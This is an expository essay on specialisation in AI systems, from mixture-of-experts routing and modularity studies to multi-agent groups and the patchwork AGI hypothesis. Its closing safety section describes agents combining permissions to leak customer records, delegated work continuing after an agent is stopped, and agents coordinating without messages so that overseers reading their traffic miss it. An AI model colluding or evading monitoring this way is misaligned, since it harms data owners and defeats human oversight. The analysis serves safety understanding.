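*y* = Σ *g*ᵢ × *E*ᵢ(*x*), where *g*ᵢ = e^(*s*ᵢ) / Σ e^(*s*ⱼ)

Here *x* is the token's list of numbers, *E*ᵢ(*x*) is the output of expert *i*, and *s*ᵢ is its score. Both sums cover only the chosen experts. Suppose four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1, and the layer keeps the two with the highest scores. Their weights are 0.73 and 0.27, so if they output 10 and 4, the layer outputs about 8.4.

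Without correction, the router may send nearly everything to a few experts, because an expert that gets more tokens receives more training, improves, and then gets still more tokens. In 2021 William Fedus and colleagues at Google discouraged this by adding a penalty to the training objective, proportional to *N* × Σ *f*ᵢ × *P*ᵢ. *N* is the number of experts, *f*ᵢ is the share of tokens that expert *i* receives, and *P*ᵢ is the average probability the router gives it. With four experts, the value is 1 if they receive equal shares and 4 if one gets everything. Other designs let each expert pick a fixed number of tokens, which *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2025) calls "expert choice".

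The main benefit is less computation. Mistral (2026) reports that Mistral Large 4 has 1.05 trillion parameters, of which only 52 billion, about 5%, are active at a time. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, each step uses four of 128 experts, plus one shared expert that is always active. If the 128 experts are the same size, each has about 8 billion parameters across all layers, so four account for about 32 billion of the active parameters. The other 20 billion, more than a third, belong to parts that every token uses.

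Goldfeder and colleagues call this kind of routing a "technological acknowledgment" that one set of parameters can't serve all tasks equally well. But Mistral Large 4 would need about 20 times as much computation if it used all its parameters for every token, so its developers would have a good reason to use experts even if tasks never interfered with each other.

A 2021 experiment by Stephen Roller and colleagues at Facebook also suggests that the router's choices matter less than expected. They assigned each token in the vocabulary to an expert by a fixed rule, in some cases at random, and the resulting models did about as well as models with trained routers. Each expert could still specialise in the tokens it received, but the rule did not match experts to subjects or tasks.

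### What the experts specialise in

In 2024, Mistral's researchers found little sign that the "experts" in their model Mixtral specialise in subjects such as law or chemistry, although the name suggests it. They compared how the model routed text from different sources, such as biology papers and philosophy. *RouterInterp* (2026) recounts that they concluded routing followed syntax more closely than topic.

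*RouterInterp* repeats the comparison on a newer model. It measures an expert's preference for a source by dividing the source's share of that expert's tokens by its share of all tokens. If computer code makes up 10% of all tokens but 30% of an expert's tokens, the expert's preference for code is 3. Some experts had strong preferences for particular sources. But an expert may also cover many small, unrelated topics, which can be spread so evenly across sources that its overall preference stays close to 1.

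Some experts have recognisable specialities. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters and an unusual router, *Grassmannian Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) found one expert that handled 78% of code tokens and 65% of mathematical ones, and another that handled 71% of proper nouns, while the rest were less specialised. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) found that experts in the last layers of another model, OLMoE, mostly perform narrow operations, such as closing brackets in mathematical notation, whatever the text is about.

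Subjects also differ in vocabulary, so an expert that seems to specialise in biology may only be receiving biological words. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) tested this by comparing the neurons (individual units inside the experts) that different kinds of text rely on. In OLMoE, the selected neurons overlapped by 24% between subjects, and by 48% when the comparison covered only tokens that appear in every kind of text. Vocabulary therefore explains part of the difference, but the model also uses different neurons for the same word in different subjects. One expert often contains neurons for several subjects, so a model's knowledge does not necessarily divide along the lines of the experts its developers built.

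Balancing the load can work against specialisation by subject. If 70% of the training text is English and each of four experts must take a quarter of the tokens, no single expert can handle all the English. *MoE Routing Testbed* (2026) avoids this conflict by training small models on equal amounts of text in languages with different scripts. Digits and punctuation belong to no particular language, so its reference router can send them to any expert.

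### Parts that nobody designed

Specialised parts can also form in networks without built-in experts. Researchers look for them by switching off a group of units and measuring the damage. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) measures both the overall loss of accuracy and how much the loss varies between categories. If removing a group lowers a model's accuracy by 20 points in French and 1 in arithmetic, the group is specialised, whereas a drop of 10 points in each means the group is important to both.

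In 2019 Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues trained one small network on 20 tasks like those that neuroscientists use to study animals. During training, groups of units formed that were each active in tasks requiring similar operations. Removing a group mainly harmed performance on those tasks. The network could also combine operations. An input signal normally specified the task, such as pointing towards a stimulus ("Go"), pointing towards it after a delay ("Delay Go") or pointing away from it ("Anti"). When the researchers added the signals for Anti and Delay Go and subtracted the signal for Go, the network pointed away after a delay.

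These specialised groups depend on the type of unit. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) repeats the experiment with 11 tasks and two types, one whose output can't fall below zero (softplus) and one whose output ranges from −1 to 1 (tanh). For each unit and each pair of tasks, it calculates

(*V*_A − *V*_B) / (*V*_A + *V*_B)

where *V* is how much the unit's activity varies during a task. A unit counts as specialised if the result is above 0.5 or below −0.5, which means that its activity varies more than three times as much in one task as in the other. For Anti and a decision task, 74% of softplus units were specialised but only 30% of tanh units. Both networks scored above 95% on every task, so a network can do many tasks well without many specialised units. (It may still have modules that consist of patterns across units, which this measure would miss.)

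Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) looked for a counterpart to the brain's language network in 18 language models. They located these units using Fedorenko's contrast between sentences and lists of meaningless words. Removing the units severely damaged performance on language tests, whereas removing random units did not. Using the same method, they also found specialised units for reasoning and social understanding, but only in some models.

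*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) used the same kind of contrast to find units for social understanding and units for demanding reasoning. Removing the reasoning units harmed performance on social tests more than removing the social units did. Removing the units that responded least to a task also had an effect, so a unit's activity is an unreliable guide to what it contributes.

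Evidence of specialisation is stronger for grammar. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) examined an Italian language model with 1,300 units. Removing three of them reduced accuracy on a difficult form of grammatical agreement to 52–56%, where guessing would give 50%. Larger models are less fragile. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) removed the 1% of units most relevant to each kind of agreement in seven models. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.6%, compared with 1.7% when random units were removed, but the average drop ranged from 0.8% to 20.9% across models.

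Researchers can also test for a double dissociation between languages, as neurologists do between abilities. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) found that removing units selective for Chinese harmed Chinese more than English in all 17 models tested. Only five showed the full double dissociation, in which removing the English units also harmed English significantly more than Chinese. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) found parameters specific to English, Chinese or French, and a shared core. Removing the core made the models' predictions drastically worse, while removing the parameters for one language did narrower damage.

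Developers can make such divisions clearer by training for them. In Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners, AlKhamissi and colleagues divided the layers of an existing language model into four experts, for language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world. They first trained each expert on examples of its subject, then trained the whole model together. Removing an expert greatly lowered scores on tests in its subject, and the intact model did at least as well as comparable models without these divisions. A model can therefore have brain-like modules and still perform well, but this experiment can't show that ordinary training produces them.

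### Shared features and a common workspace

Individual neurons are often hard to interpret because they respond to several unrelated things. In 2023 Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic studied a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model and split its activity into more than 4,000 *features*, patterns that each represented something recognisable, such as legal language or DNA sequences. A network can store more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in the space of all the neurons' activity. The features rarely interfere with each other because few are active at once.

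Researchers can then remove a direction instead of a neuron. If a layer's activity is (3, 4) and a feature points along the first axis, removing the feature leaves (0, 4). Real features usually involve many neurons, which still contribute to other features after the removal. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) removed features specific to one language this way and found that the models' predictions changed mainly in that language.

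Other features serve many tasks. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) studied such features in Anthropic's Claude models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each word in the vocabulary, they calculated the direction in the model's activity that, on average, makes the model more likely to produce that word at that point or later. About 25 of these directions are active in the model at a time, and they account for less than 10% of the variation in its activity.

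They still carry much of the model's unwritten reasoning. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to work out that the animal is a spider. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", and the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, such replacements changed the answer as intended 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

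Many different operations can use the same direction. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 such operations, only 76 of 192 replacements worked, and 101 worked when the researchers doubled the strength of the change. Replacements worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may handle small numbers elsewhere, or represent them in a way their method doesn't capture.

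Automatic skills don't seem to need these directions. When the researchers replaced the "Spanish" direction with the "French" one while the model read a Spanish passage, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in the passage's language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Removing the ten strongest directions at each point, across many layers, reduced accuracy on two-step reasoning questions almost to zero but had little effect on classifying text or finding an answer in a passage. It also harmed performance on school mathematics much less when the model could write out its steps.

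Gurnee and colleagues compare this to the *global workspace*, a theory in neuroscience in which specialised processes in the brain share a small amount of information by making it widely available. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) discusses the comparison. Dehaene and Naccache exchanged ideas with Anthropic during the work, which developed partly in response to their questions. The finding also resembles Fodor's division between automatic systems and a general reasoner. But Gurnee and colleagues found a division between flexible and automatic processing, and each side may handle every subject. They did not show that the automatic side consists of separate modules.

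### Learning many tasks together

Transfer between tasks that share parts of a network depends on the changes each task requires. Suppose a network has two adjustable connections, and the best small change is (+3, +1) for task A and (−2, +2) for task B. Making A's change reduces A's error by 3² + 1² = 10 units but increases B's by 4, because (3 × −2) + (1 × 2) = −4. Training on both tasks adds the two changes, giving (+1, +3), which reduces A's error by 6 and B's by 4. Both tasks improve, but more slowly than they would alone (10 for A and 8 for B).

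Experiments with many languages show both effects. In 2020 Alexis Conneau and colleagues at Facebook trained models of the same size on different numbers of languages. Going from 7 to 15 languages improved results, especially for languages with little text. Adding more languages after that made the models worse, and average accuracy on a reasoning test fell from 71.8% with 7 languages to 67.7% with 100. The researchers called this decline the "curse of multilinguality" and found that it was weaker in larger models.

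In the same year, Dmitry Lepikhin and colleagues at Google compared separate and shared systems for translating 100 languages into English. They measured quality with BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how closely its wording matches a human translation.

| System | Parameters | Average BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| 100 separate models | 0.4 billion each | 30.8 |
| One ordinary model | 2.3 billion | 36.9 |
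| One mixture of experts | 600 billion | 44.3 |

The ordinary shared model outperformed the separate models, even though it had far fewer parameters than their combined 40 billion. But it was almost six times as large as any one of them, so its lead reflects size as well as positive transfer. The mixture of experts did better still. This partly supports Goldfeder and colleagues, since extra experts add capacity and reduce the competition for it between languages. However, the experts helped a single model cover 100 languages, and most of those languages benefited from sharing it.

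Robots provide a similar comparison. In 2023 the Open X-Embodiment collaboration combined data from 22 types of robot. Where a laboratory had little data, a small model with 35 million parameters, trained on data from several of these robots, succeeded about 50% more often than the laboratory's own method. On Google's robot, which had plenty of data, the same training reduced the small model's success rate from 92% to 73%. A model with 55 billion parameters succeeded 91% of the time, so the drop almost disappeared. The larger model had also learned from text and images on the web, which may explain part of the difference.

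Joint training also gave Google's robot new skills. On tasks that appeared only in another robot's data, the large model succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 27% for a version trained on data from Google's robot alone. When the researchers left out the other robot's data, success fell to 43%.

Size also affects whether training one model on different media helps or hurts. Armen Aghajanyan and colleagues at Meta (2023) trained models on pairs of data types, such as speech and text. Small models trained on a pair did worse than separate models trained on each type, but the researchers calculated that combined training should start to help at about 28 billion parameters. They then trained a 30-billion-parameter model on speech and text, and it outperformed models trained on either alone.

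So competition for capacity causes much of the negative transfer in joint training, and using a larger model can reduce that transfer. This doesn't help a developer who needs a model small enough to run on a robot or a phone. It also doesn't prevent the loss of skills that Liu and colleagues found when they retrained a general model mostly on proteins. That model learned its tasks in sequence, so the new training could overwrite skills it didn't cover.

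### Whether a part can work alone

A trained network can be decomposable in the sense that removing some units harms one ability much more than others. Simon's near-decomposability is stricter, since it requires parts to interact weakly while the system is working. In a typical language model, all the layers read from and add to the same list of numbers for each token, so a change in one layer can affect every later one. Removal experiments don't measure how strong these interactions normally are.

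They also show only that a part is necessary. Without three of its units, the Italian model could no longer handle some forms of agreement, but those units can't produce a sentence by themselves. The experts in a mixture of experts can't work alone either. They rely on the shared parts to combine information from different words, and an expert in one layer isn't paired with a particular expert in the next. A developer therefore can't extract one expert from Mistral Large 4 and use it as a separate legal adviser.

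Developers can sometimes cut a model down to the parts a task needs if they also retrain it. In 2022 Tianyu Chen and colleagues gradually removed experts from a model while training it on a single task, until one expert remained in each layer. Averaged over six types of task, the smaller models kept 99.3% of the benefit of having many experts, and they ran twice as fast. The remaining experts had adapted to the task during this training, so the result doesn't show that they could already do it.

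Removal is easier when developers plan for it. In 2025 Weijia Shi and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI and elsewhere introduced FlexOlmo, a mixture of experts for organisations that don't want to share their data. Each organisation trains an expert alongside a fixed copy of a public model, and the developers then combine the experts. The combined model did 41% better on average than the public model alone. An organisation can later withdraw its expert without anyone retraining the rest, but the expert doesn't work without the public model's other parts.

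## General capability from groups of specialised agents

An expert subnetwork in Mistral Large 4 can't work without the rest of the model, but an AI agent can be a complete system that one company builds and another pays to use. General capability could therefore appear first in a group of agents, even if each agent can do only some kinds of task. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued for this possibility, the patchwork AGI hypothesis, in December 2025.

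### How a patchwork could become general

The argument starts from the uneven abilities of AI models. Different tools and scaffolding make agents more varied still. Suppose three agents can each do 60% of the tasks on a long list. If their failures are independent, the chance that all three fail on a task is 0.4³, or about 6%, so together they can do about 94% of the list, as long as each task reaches an agent that can do it. If the three agents are identical, they can still do only 60%.

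An agent that can't do a task may also split it into easier ones, buy the missing skill from another agent, or hire a person. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that human help makes general capability much easier to achieve. They would still count the network as patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if people did only narrow or physical jobs while the agents set the objectives and coordinated the work.

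Agents can help one another only if they can communicate. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol gives models a standard way to connect to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol lets agents discover one another's skills and hand over tasks. A standard reduces the software needed to connect 10 agents to 20 tools from as many as 200 pieces, one for each pair, to 30, one for each agent and each tool. Tomašev and colleagues think such protocols may matter as much as the agents' own skills. If connecting agents still takes a lot of work, the network will stay sparse and general capability will take longer to emerge.

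Another argument for using groups of specialised agents is cost. The most capable models are too expensive for most tasks, so businesses often choose cheaper ones that are good enough. This demand could support many specialised agents, along with software that sends each task to a suitable one. Specialists might remain slightly cheaper even if the best models became much cheaper. But such a small saving would cover the cost of developing a specialist only if the specialist had many users.

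A patchwork AGI might go unnoticed at first, because developers usually test individual agents rather than networks of them. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete, how quickly new collaborations produce new abilities, and whether some agents form stable clusters that exchange a lot of information. A patchwork AGI could emerge gradually, or suddenly if somebody introduced a much better orchestrator.

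Their main sign of general capability is that a network routinely solves problems in many fields that none of its members can solve alone. This can mislead if the members are copies of one model with different tools, because a single copy with all those tools might do just as well. A fair test has to compare the network with that single copy.

### Arguments for specialists and for groups of general agents

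Some researchers want to build groups of specialists deliberately. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (Belova, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) proposes "societies" of small language models that each master one field, coordinated by a small general model. To evaluate a new drug, the general model might send legal questions to one specialist and biochemical questions to another, and the specialists would then reconcile their findings. Only the models needed for a question would run, so Belova's team expects a society to use far less energy than one large model, and perhaps to run on a phone.

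They would train the specialists partly on exercises generated from *knowledge graphs*, which store facts as links between things. If a graph records that drug A blocks an enzyme and that this enzyme breaks down drug B, a program can follow the links and write a question about a patient who takes both. The answer is that drug B may build up in the body. This is a promising source of reliable training data, but only in fields where someone has recorded the important facts this way. The orchestrator is also a weak point, as Ngo argued about Drexler's services. If it is a small model with little legal knowledge, it may miss a legal issue raised by a question about a drug.

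Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) offer mathematical arguments for groups in *Position*. They call the first the "average trap". In a simple version, a model has two tasks and one adjustable number. The best setting is 0 for task A and 10 for task B, and the error on each task is the square of the distance from its best setting. A model that has to use one setting for both does best at 5, with an error of 25 on each task, while two specialists make no error. But a large network may have settings that work very well for both tasks, and it can use the input to tell which task it faces. The proof assumes that the tasks have different best settings, so it doesn't show how much error sharing settings causes in real models.

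Their second argument concerns the number of examples a learner needs. They assume that when a task depends on *d* separate quantities, the error shrinks in proportion to *N*^(−1/*d*), where *N* is the number of examples. Halving the error then takes 2*ᵈ* times as many examples: 4 times as many when *d* is 2, and 1,024 times as many when *d* is 10. Specialists that each handle only a few quantities would therefore need far fewer examples than one model that handles them all.

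This comparison favours the group because the single model learns nothing about how the tasks divide, while the group has a router that makes almost no mistakes. The comparison also leaves out anything the tasks have in common. In Lepikhin's experiment with 100 languages, one shared model translated better than 100 smaller separate ones, which suggests that the benefits of common structure can outweigh those of separation.

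In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) consider groups whose members are already general. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, which they describe as more capable than large organisations of people.) AGIs could form a fully automated company, whose AI chief executive could communicate with every employee directly rather than through layers of managers. Such a company might be a collective superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, but its members would not have to be specialists.

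### Experiments on single agents and groups

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a research product in which a lead agent plans a search and gives parts of it to other agents, usually three to five at once. One task that suited the group was naming all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The group divided the work and found the answers, while a single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed. On an internal research test, a group with Claude Opus 4 in the lead and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 in the other roles outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2%.

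Much of this gain may come from the group doing more work. According to Anthropic, a single agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a group uses about 15 times as many, or nearly four times as many as the single agent. If that ratio applied to the internal test, the group used about twice as many tokens per point scored. A customer may gladly pay for the extra tokens when the answer is important, but the test doesn't show what one agent could have done with as many tokens. In another test, which involved finding obscure facts online, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance.

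In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) at Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested up to nine models on each of six kinds of task, both as single agents and in four kinds of group. In an *independent* group, agents work separately and the system joins their answers. In a *centralised* group, an orchestrator assigns and checks the work. In a *decentralised* group, agents discuss the task with one another, and a *hybrid* group has both an orchestrator and some discussion. The researchers tried to hold the budget constant, and every arrangement had an average of about 4,800 tokens of reasoning per attempt.

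| Task | Single agent's success | Best group's success | Change with best group | Change with worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information online | 31.8% | 34.7% | +9% | −35% |
| Common office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | +6% | −11% |
| Work at a computer's command line | 34.4% | 35.0% | +2% | −19% |
| Repairing faults in software | 52.2% | 51.1% | −2% | −15% |
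| Making objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | −39% | −70% |

The changes are relative to the single agent's success rate. They average −0.3% across all tasks and groups, so the choice of task matters far more than the number of agents.

Financial analysis divides well because one agent can read a company's filings while others study regulatory news and the effects on the company's operations. Crafting in the video game Minecraft, by contrast, is a sequence in which each step depends on the last. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed six blocks and crafted the wall. A centralised group assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall, although every agent could already see the inventory.

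Such coordination takes more turns, so a fixed token budget leaves fewer tokens for each. Single agents took an average of 7.2 turns per task, centralised groups 27.7 and hybrid groups 44.3. With a budget of 4,800 tokens, a single agent can use about 670 per turn and a centralised group about 170.

Kim and colleagues also propose, as a rule of thumb, that groups help when a single agent succeeds less than about 45% of the time and do harm when it succeeds more often. The rule predicted the direction of the effect in 15 of 16 comparisons, but each used only 20 problems, and chance can produce the same pattern. Suppose a single agent and a group would both succeed 45% of the time in the long run, but on a short test the single agent happens to score 55% and the group 45%. The group then seems 10 points worse. Luck that raises the single agent's score also lowers the group's apparent gain, so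 high single-agent scores will tend to go with low gains even if grouping makes no difference.

In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) tested the rule on customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company, with a language model playing the customer. In their group, an orchestrator talked to the customer, a second agent used the database and a third advised on company policy. They limited the group's tokens according to how many the single agent had used. Over about 7,950 conversations, the group did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 comparisons that met their basic checks and tied in the other. In their main analysis, the group scored 28 points lower on average. The rule predicted a benefit in two of the comparisons, but the group scored 13 and 22 points lower in those. Without a token limit, the group at best matched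 the single agent, using 5.5 times as many tokens.

However, Yang and Shi acknowledge that this group had a serious flaw. The orchestrator planned without seeing descriptions of the tools, and the database agent carried out only about a quarter of the orchestrator's database changes exactly as ordered. They built a corrected version but did not repeat the full experiment with it. Replacing the model that played the customer also turned the tie into a 10-point lead for the group. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about well-designed groups, but it shows how badly a division of labour can fail when one agent lacks information that another has.

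Any group risks losing information in this way, because its members must compress what they know into messages. Yang and Shi explain that, in theory, a single agent that makes perfect use of everything it has read is at least as efficient as any group with the same thinking budget. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compared the two at equal budgets on questions that require several linked steps, and the single agents did better. But real models often make poor use of very long texts, which gives groups an advantage when a task involves more material than one agent can handle. This is one reason Anthropic's agents each read separate material and pass on only the important parts.

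Another, simpler way to spend extra tokens is to ask one model the same question five times and take the most common answer. Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), whose work Yang and Shi summarise, found that this mostly did better than automatically designed groups of agents costing up to ten times as much. The exception was a set of very hard mathematics problems.

### Whether the agents were specialists

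These experiments are better evidence about the number of systems than about specialisation. Yang and Shi built all the agents in their group from one model, and Kim and colleagues did the same in their main experiments. Anthropic used two general models and gave each agent its role through instructions. Genewein and colleagues describe specialisation in today's groups as "often superficial", and say the gains in efficiency often come from working in parallel. The large improvement in financial analysis is therefore evidence for using several agents on such tasks, but not for building narrow ones.

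In a smaller experiment, Kim and colleagues mixed different models in 13 groups that searched for information online. Mixed centralised groups scored an average of 12.6 points lower than groups using only the stronger model, and mixed decentralised groups scored 2 points higher. These results don't settle the matter either, because the models differed mainly in overall strength. A fair test of specialists would combine models that are each better than the general model at their own part of the job.

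Customer service provides some evidence that a specialised part can help. According to Yang and Shi, Kang and colleagues (2026) added a checker designed for customer service conversations, which raised scores on airline tasks by 6 to 12 points. The measure was strict, since an agent had to complete a task on all four attempts, but the researchers did not give both systems the same budget. General agents that call AlphaFold are a clearer case, because AlphaFold can do something that general models can't.

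### When a cheap specialist pays

Peter Belcak and colleagues at the chip company Nvidia argued in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) that small models would handle most tasks in agent systems, because agents mostly use a language model for narrow, repetitive jobs, such as putting data into a fixed format. They counted most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters as small, and estimated that running one with 7 billion costs 10 to 30 times less than running a much larger model. They proposed recording the requests that an agent sends to a large model, grouping similar ones, and training a small model for each group. These models would be real specialists, although the large model would still handle requests that need broader ability.

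Belcak and colleagues examined three open-source agent systems and estimated that small models could handle 40–70% of the requests. They based these estimates on judgement and did not test them by replacing the models. Nvidia also has a commercial interest, because it develops small models and sells processors for both data centres and personal computers. It would profit from wider use of agents whatever size of model they used.

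Even an unreliable specialist can save money. Suppose a general model costs $1 per task and a specialist costs 10 cents. A firm tries the specialist first and pays for the general model only if the specialist fails. If the specialist succeeds with probability *p*, the average cost in dollars is

0.10 + (1 − *p*) × 1

The average cost is less than $1 whenever *p* is above 10%, and it is 30 cents if the specialist succeeds 80% of the time.

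The calculation assumes the firm detects every failure for free. If checking an answer costs 30 cents, the specialist has to succeed more than 40% of the time. Checks can also miss failures. Suppose the specialist succeeds 80% of the time and a free check misses a quarter of its failures, so 5% of tasks end in an undetected error. The firm then spends 25 cents per task on the two models and saves 75 cents. If the general model makes no errors, the saving disappears once an undetected error costs more than $15 (0.75 / 0.05). A shop may accept that risk for product descriptions, but a law firm probably won't for contracts.

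Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou tested a similar arrangement in 2023 with FrugalGPT, which sends queries to cheaper models first and uses a small trained model to score their answers. On one of their tests, it matched GPT-4 at 98% lower cost. The cheaper models were mostly general too, so routing can save money without specialists.

Surveys from 2025 suggest that firms used several models but rarely trained their own specialists. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz surveyed 100 chief information officers and found that 37% used five or more models, up from 29% a year earlier. *Measuring Agents in Production*, by Melissa Pan and colleagues, reported that 70% of the agents it studied in everyday use relied on instructions to existing models instead of training models for the job.

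### Long jobs and handovers

Specialists could also be worthwhile because they make fewer mistakes. This matters most in long jobs, where the chances of success at each step multiply, as they do for Simon's watchmakers. If a job has 20 steps, each with a 98% chance of success, and one failure ruins the result, the job succeeds about 67% of the time (0.98²⁰). Specialists with a 99% chance of success at each step raise this to about 82%.

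But dividing the job adds handovers. If the specialists pass the work on ten times, and each handover has a 1% chance of losing something important, the job succeeds only 74% of the time, which is still better than one general agent's 67%. A group of copies of the general agent with the same handovers would succeed 60% of the time, because its members would be no better at each step than the general agent alone. Dividing a sequence of steps helps only if the members' greater skill outweighs what they lose in communication.

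A group can recover some of this loss by checking its work. Kim and colleagues found that groups in which members checked one another's work, or an orchestrator checked it, made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than single agents. Independent groups, which had no such checks, made 4.6% more errors than single agents. People can also check the work. Pan and colleagues reported that 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene.

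### Safety when the capability belongs to the group

Agents that each pass a safety test may still be dangerous together. One agent might be able to read customers' records but not send messages outside the company, while another can send messages but not read the records. Together they could leak the data. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest limiting which agents can communicate, and sending risky requests through a gateway that people or other systems monitor. Developers would also have to repeat their tests when a new agent or orchestrator joined the network, even if the existing members had not changed.

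Responsibility is also harder to assign. If one agent misreads a document, a second plans from the mistake and a third transfers the money, each may have followed its instructions. Company law offers a partial model, because courts can hold a firm liable as a single entity. For networks with many owners, Tomašev and colleagues propose giving each agent a permanent identity linked to a legal owner, and keeping records that nobody can alter. Overseers would also need to track every task an agent delegates, because stopping the agent would not necessarily stop the others working for it.

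Several agents work best as safeguards if they make different mistakes. Suppose three agents check plans, and each misses 10% of the dangerous ones. If their misses are independent, one dangerous plan in 1,000 gets past all three, but if the agents are copies that miss the same plans, one in ten does. Agents from different developers should be safer than copies, but they may still share weaknesses if they learned from similar data.

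People may also be able to inspect what passes between the members of a group, which Drexler saw as a safety advantage of open agencies. Tomašev and colleagues think this could make a group easier to govern than a single general model. However, agents may exchange far more messages than people can review, and they don't always need messages to coordinate. Economists have found that pricing programs can learn to keep prices high by observing one another's prices, so an overseer could read all their messages without detecting the coordination.
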